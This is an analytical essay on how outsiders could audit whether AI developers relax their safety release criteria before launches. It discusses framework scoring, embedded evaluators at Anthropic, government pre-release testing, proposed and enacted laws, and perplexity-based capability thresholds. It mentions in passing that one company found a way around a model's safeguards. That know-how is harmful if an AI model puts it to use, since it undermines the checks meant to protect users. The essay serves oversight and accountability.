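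A better baseline is the same developer's record when no launch was near. If 12 of 20 earlier changes loosened a condition, compared with 9 of the 10 late ones, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the nine late changes look much less suspicious against this baseline.

The edits may also not be independent, since ten edits from a single rewrite may all follow from one decision, which makes them closer to one coin toss than to ten. Counting edits also gives a trivial edit as much weight as the removal of a safeguard, so a developer could hide one serious loosening among nine small tightenings. Someone who doesn't know the launch date should classify the changes and judge how much each one matters.

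The check can raise false alarms and miss real loosening. An auditor who applies it to 50 honest releases, each with ten late changes, has a 42% chance of at least one false alarm. If pressure makes 80% of late changes loosen something, the check detects this only 38% of the time in a release with ten late changes. Few releases will have that many, so the check is mainly useful for examining a developer's record over several years.

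### What twelve frameworks let an outsider check

An audit needs criteria precise enough for someone to notice a change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, measured how close published policies come to this. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

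| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining every company's best practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Vague wording is the most serious obstacle. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An auditor can't show that a company broke such a condition, and the company has little need to edit it. SaferAI's researchers also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They note that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was legitimate.

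The documents also rarely mention the people inside the companies who could do the checking. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The frameworks often don't make clear who holds a veto. An outsider using public documents can therefore sometimes make the first of the four comparisons, but usually can't make the other three.

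These scores rate companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and the scoring involves judgment. The scores also predate some rewrites of those policies, including Anthropic's in February 2026. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those practices is already in at least one company's written policy, so it is hard to argue that any of them is impossible, though adopting them all might be expensive.

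### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators could fill much of this gap because they work inside a developer and can see internal records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to having such evaluators, with access like an employee's. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted content.

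Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needed Anthropic's approval to publish its review of one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in a middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worried about the companies choosing their own reviewers.

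The first results come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that evidence was withheld.

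A release audit would need test plans, dates, attempt counts and old policy drafts, which reveal little about how to build a model, so a developer would have less reason to redact them. The ban on privileged information could be a bigger problem. If a company asks its lawyers whether a safeguard applies, as might happen in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, evaluators might not be able to see the memo explaining the company's interpretation.

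Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about workload is sound for a general review of Anthropic. Checking one release against one frozen list would be a much smaller job. Thezvi thinks the access falls short of what the companies promised.

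### Government tests before release

The US government tests frontier models before release through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sexton notes that the tests are voluntary and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessments. He wants a budget of at least $100 million a year and mandatory vetting that blocks the release of any model that fails. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides when to hand over the model, and therefore how long testers have before launch. Sexton's requirements for mandatory vetting don't include a minimum testing time either, so government tests can be shortened just as a company's own tests can.

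Officials can already stop a model, but they have no published criteria for doing so. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Sexton, the order was not based on a systematic evaluation, and when officials lifted it they did not explain what had made the model safe. An auditor could not check whether that decision relaxed the criteria, because the government never stated any.

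The FRONTIER Act, which two representatives from opposite parties introduced in Congress in July, would create a more formal scheme. The commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, describes its tiers. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire licensed assessors to judge whether the framework is adequate. This assessment matters because a compliance audit alone would reward a company for setting weak conditions and meeting them.

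WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". But as Sexton observes, the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. Release would therefore remain the default unless the secretary intervened. The assessors would also depend on fees from the companies they judge.

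### Legal duties when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to requiring the dated record that an audit needs. A large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading claims about whether they follow their frameworks. According to the SaferAI study, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

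The law punishes a developer for departing from its framework but not for weakening it first. A company that can't meet a condition can change it, release the model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change, perhaps when the model is already in use. The fine is also small compared with the cost of waiting. In the invented example, it is a twentieth of what one missed date costs the company.

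The European Union's AI Act lets developers show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their framework and any updates within five business days of confirming them, with a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The regulator gets a prompt and fairly complete record, but the public may see only a summary.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the Californian law with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported. They are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. New York's act, which legislators revised to resemble California's, takes effect in January 2027. Transparency makes it easier to find out that a developer has loosened a condition, but doesn't prevent the developer from doing so.

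Developers can also keep one document for their legal duties and another for in-house use, as OpenAI does. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and use another in practice. Having two documents doesn't show that either is insincere. But if the condition that decides a release appears only in the in-house policy, the legal duty to justify changes may not apply to it.

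### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed limits that one company could not loosen on its own. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises the five-part law that Amodei outlined. Developers would have to assess risks before internal training and use, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, and evaluators would work inside the companies. No one could use a powerful new model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days had passed. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked if a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

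A company could still sell a model during the 60-to-90-day wait, as long as it didn't use the model to build a successor. The wait could help a release gate indirectly, since engineers would take longer to replace the version that testers are examining. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require at least 60.

The fifth part is the most directly relevant to relaxed criteria, because a company with a launch date would no longer control the limit. Pressure would then fall on whoever sets the limit and on the tests that show whether a model has passed it. Thezvi supports testing and audits but doubts they would be strong enough to deal with a developer determined to game them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports objections that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, including one from Greg Casar, a congressman who wants to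 ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common rules.

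OpenAI would use perplexity together with other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means better predictions. Anyone with the model and the text can calculate it, so it is less open to dispute than a panel's judgment of whether an answer would help an attacker.

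A model's perplexity depends on the text used to measure it and on how the developer's software divides words into pieces, so a shared standard would have to fix both. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure danger. Better tools can make a model far more capable of a cyberattack without changing its perplexity, which is presumably one reason OpenAI wants other evaluations as well. The company also expects the limits to change as safeguards improve. Developers would need a rule for those changes, because otherwise they could raise a limit together just as the next generation of models was about to reach it.

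### The case against rigid criteria

Fixed criteria can preserve a mistake. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks from AI would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. The same applies to a company's own criteria. Anthropic found it very hard to assess whether a model had reached its threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, and keeping that threshold fixed would not have improved the assessment.

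An expiry date helps with this problem. If every condition lapses after a year unless the developer gives reasons for renewing it, staff have to defend old tests as well as new ones. A test may also prove faulty during a release, for instance because its answer key is wrong. The developer can then allow a correction if an outsider confirms the error and applies the corrected test to earlier models too. A correction that turns a fail into a pass only for the model awaiting release would need more explanation.

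Strict rules may also favour large companies. Amuse on X imagines a market in which only three firms are licensed to inspect models and each appointment takes nine months. A new developer with a safe model could run out of money while it waited. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by requiring licensed assessors only for the largest developers and ordering a yearly study of the assessor market. But any compulsory review can become a bottleneck, which gives everyone a reason to shorten the tests.

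The hardest objection is that customers may leave for a less careful rival. Suppose a careful company's new model, with one condition unmet, carries 2 units of risk per customer, while its older model carries 0.5 and a rival's model carries 3. If the company holds back the new model, some customers stay with the old one and the rest switch to the rival's. Total risk is lower than it would be with a release if fewer than 60% of customers switch, and higher if more do. A company that expects to lose more than 60% could therefore argue honestly that keeping its own condition would make the world less safe.

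This argument fits accidents, which become more likely as more people use a model. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because an attacker will choose the rival's model whether or not the careful company's ordinary customers move to it. The company would also estimate the 60% itself, shortly before a launch, when it has most to gain from a high figure. To rely on the argument, it should write the break-even point and the method of estimation into the frozen criteria, where an auditor can compare them with what customers did afterwards.
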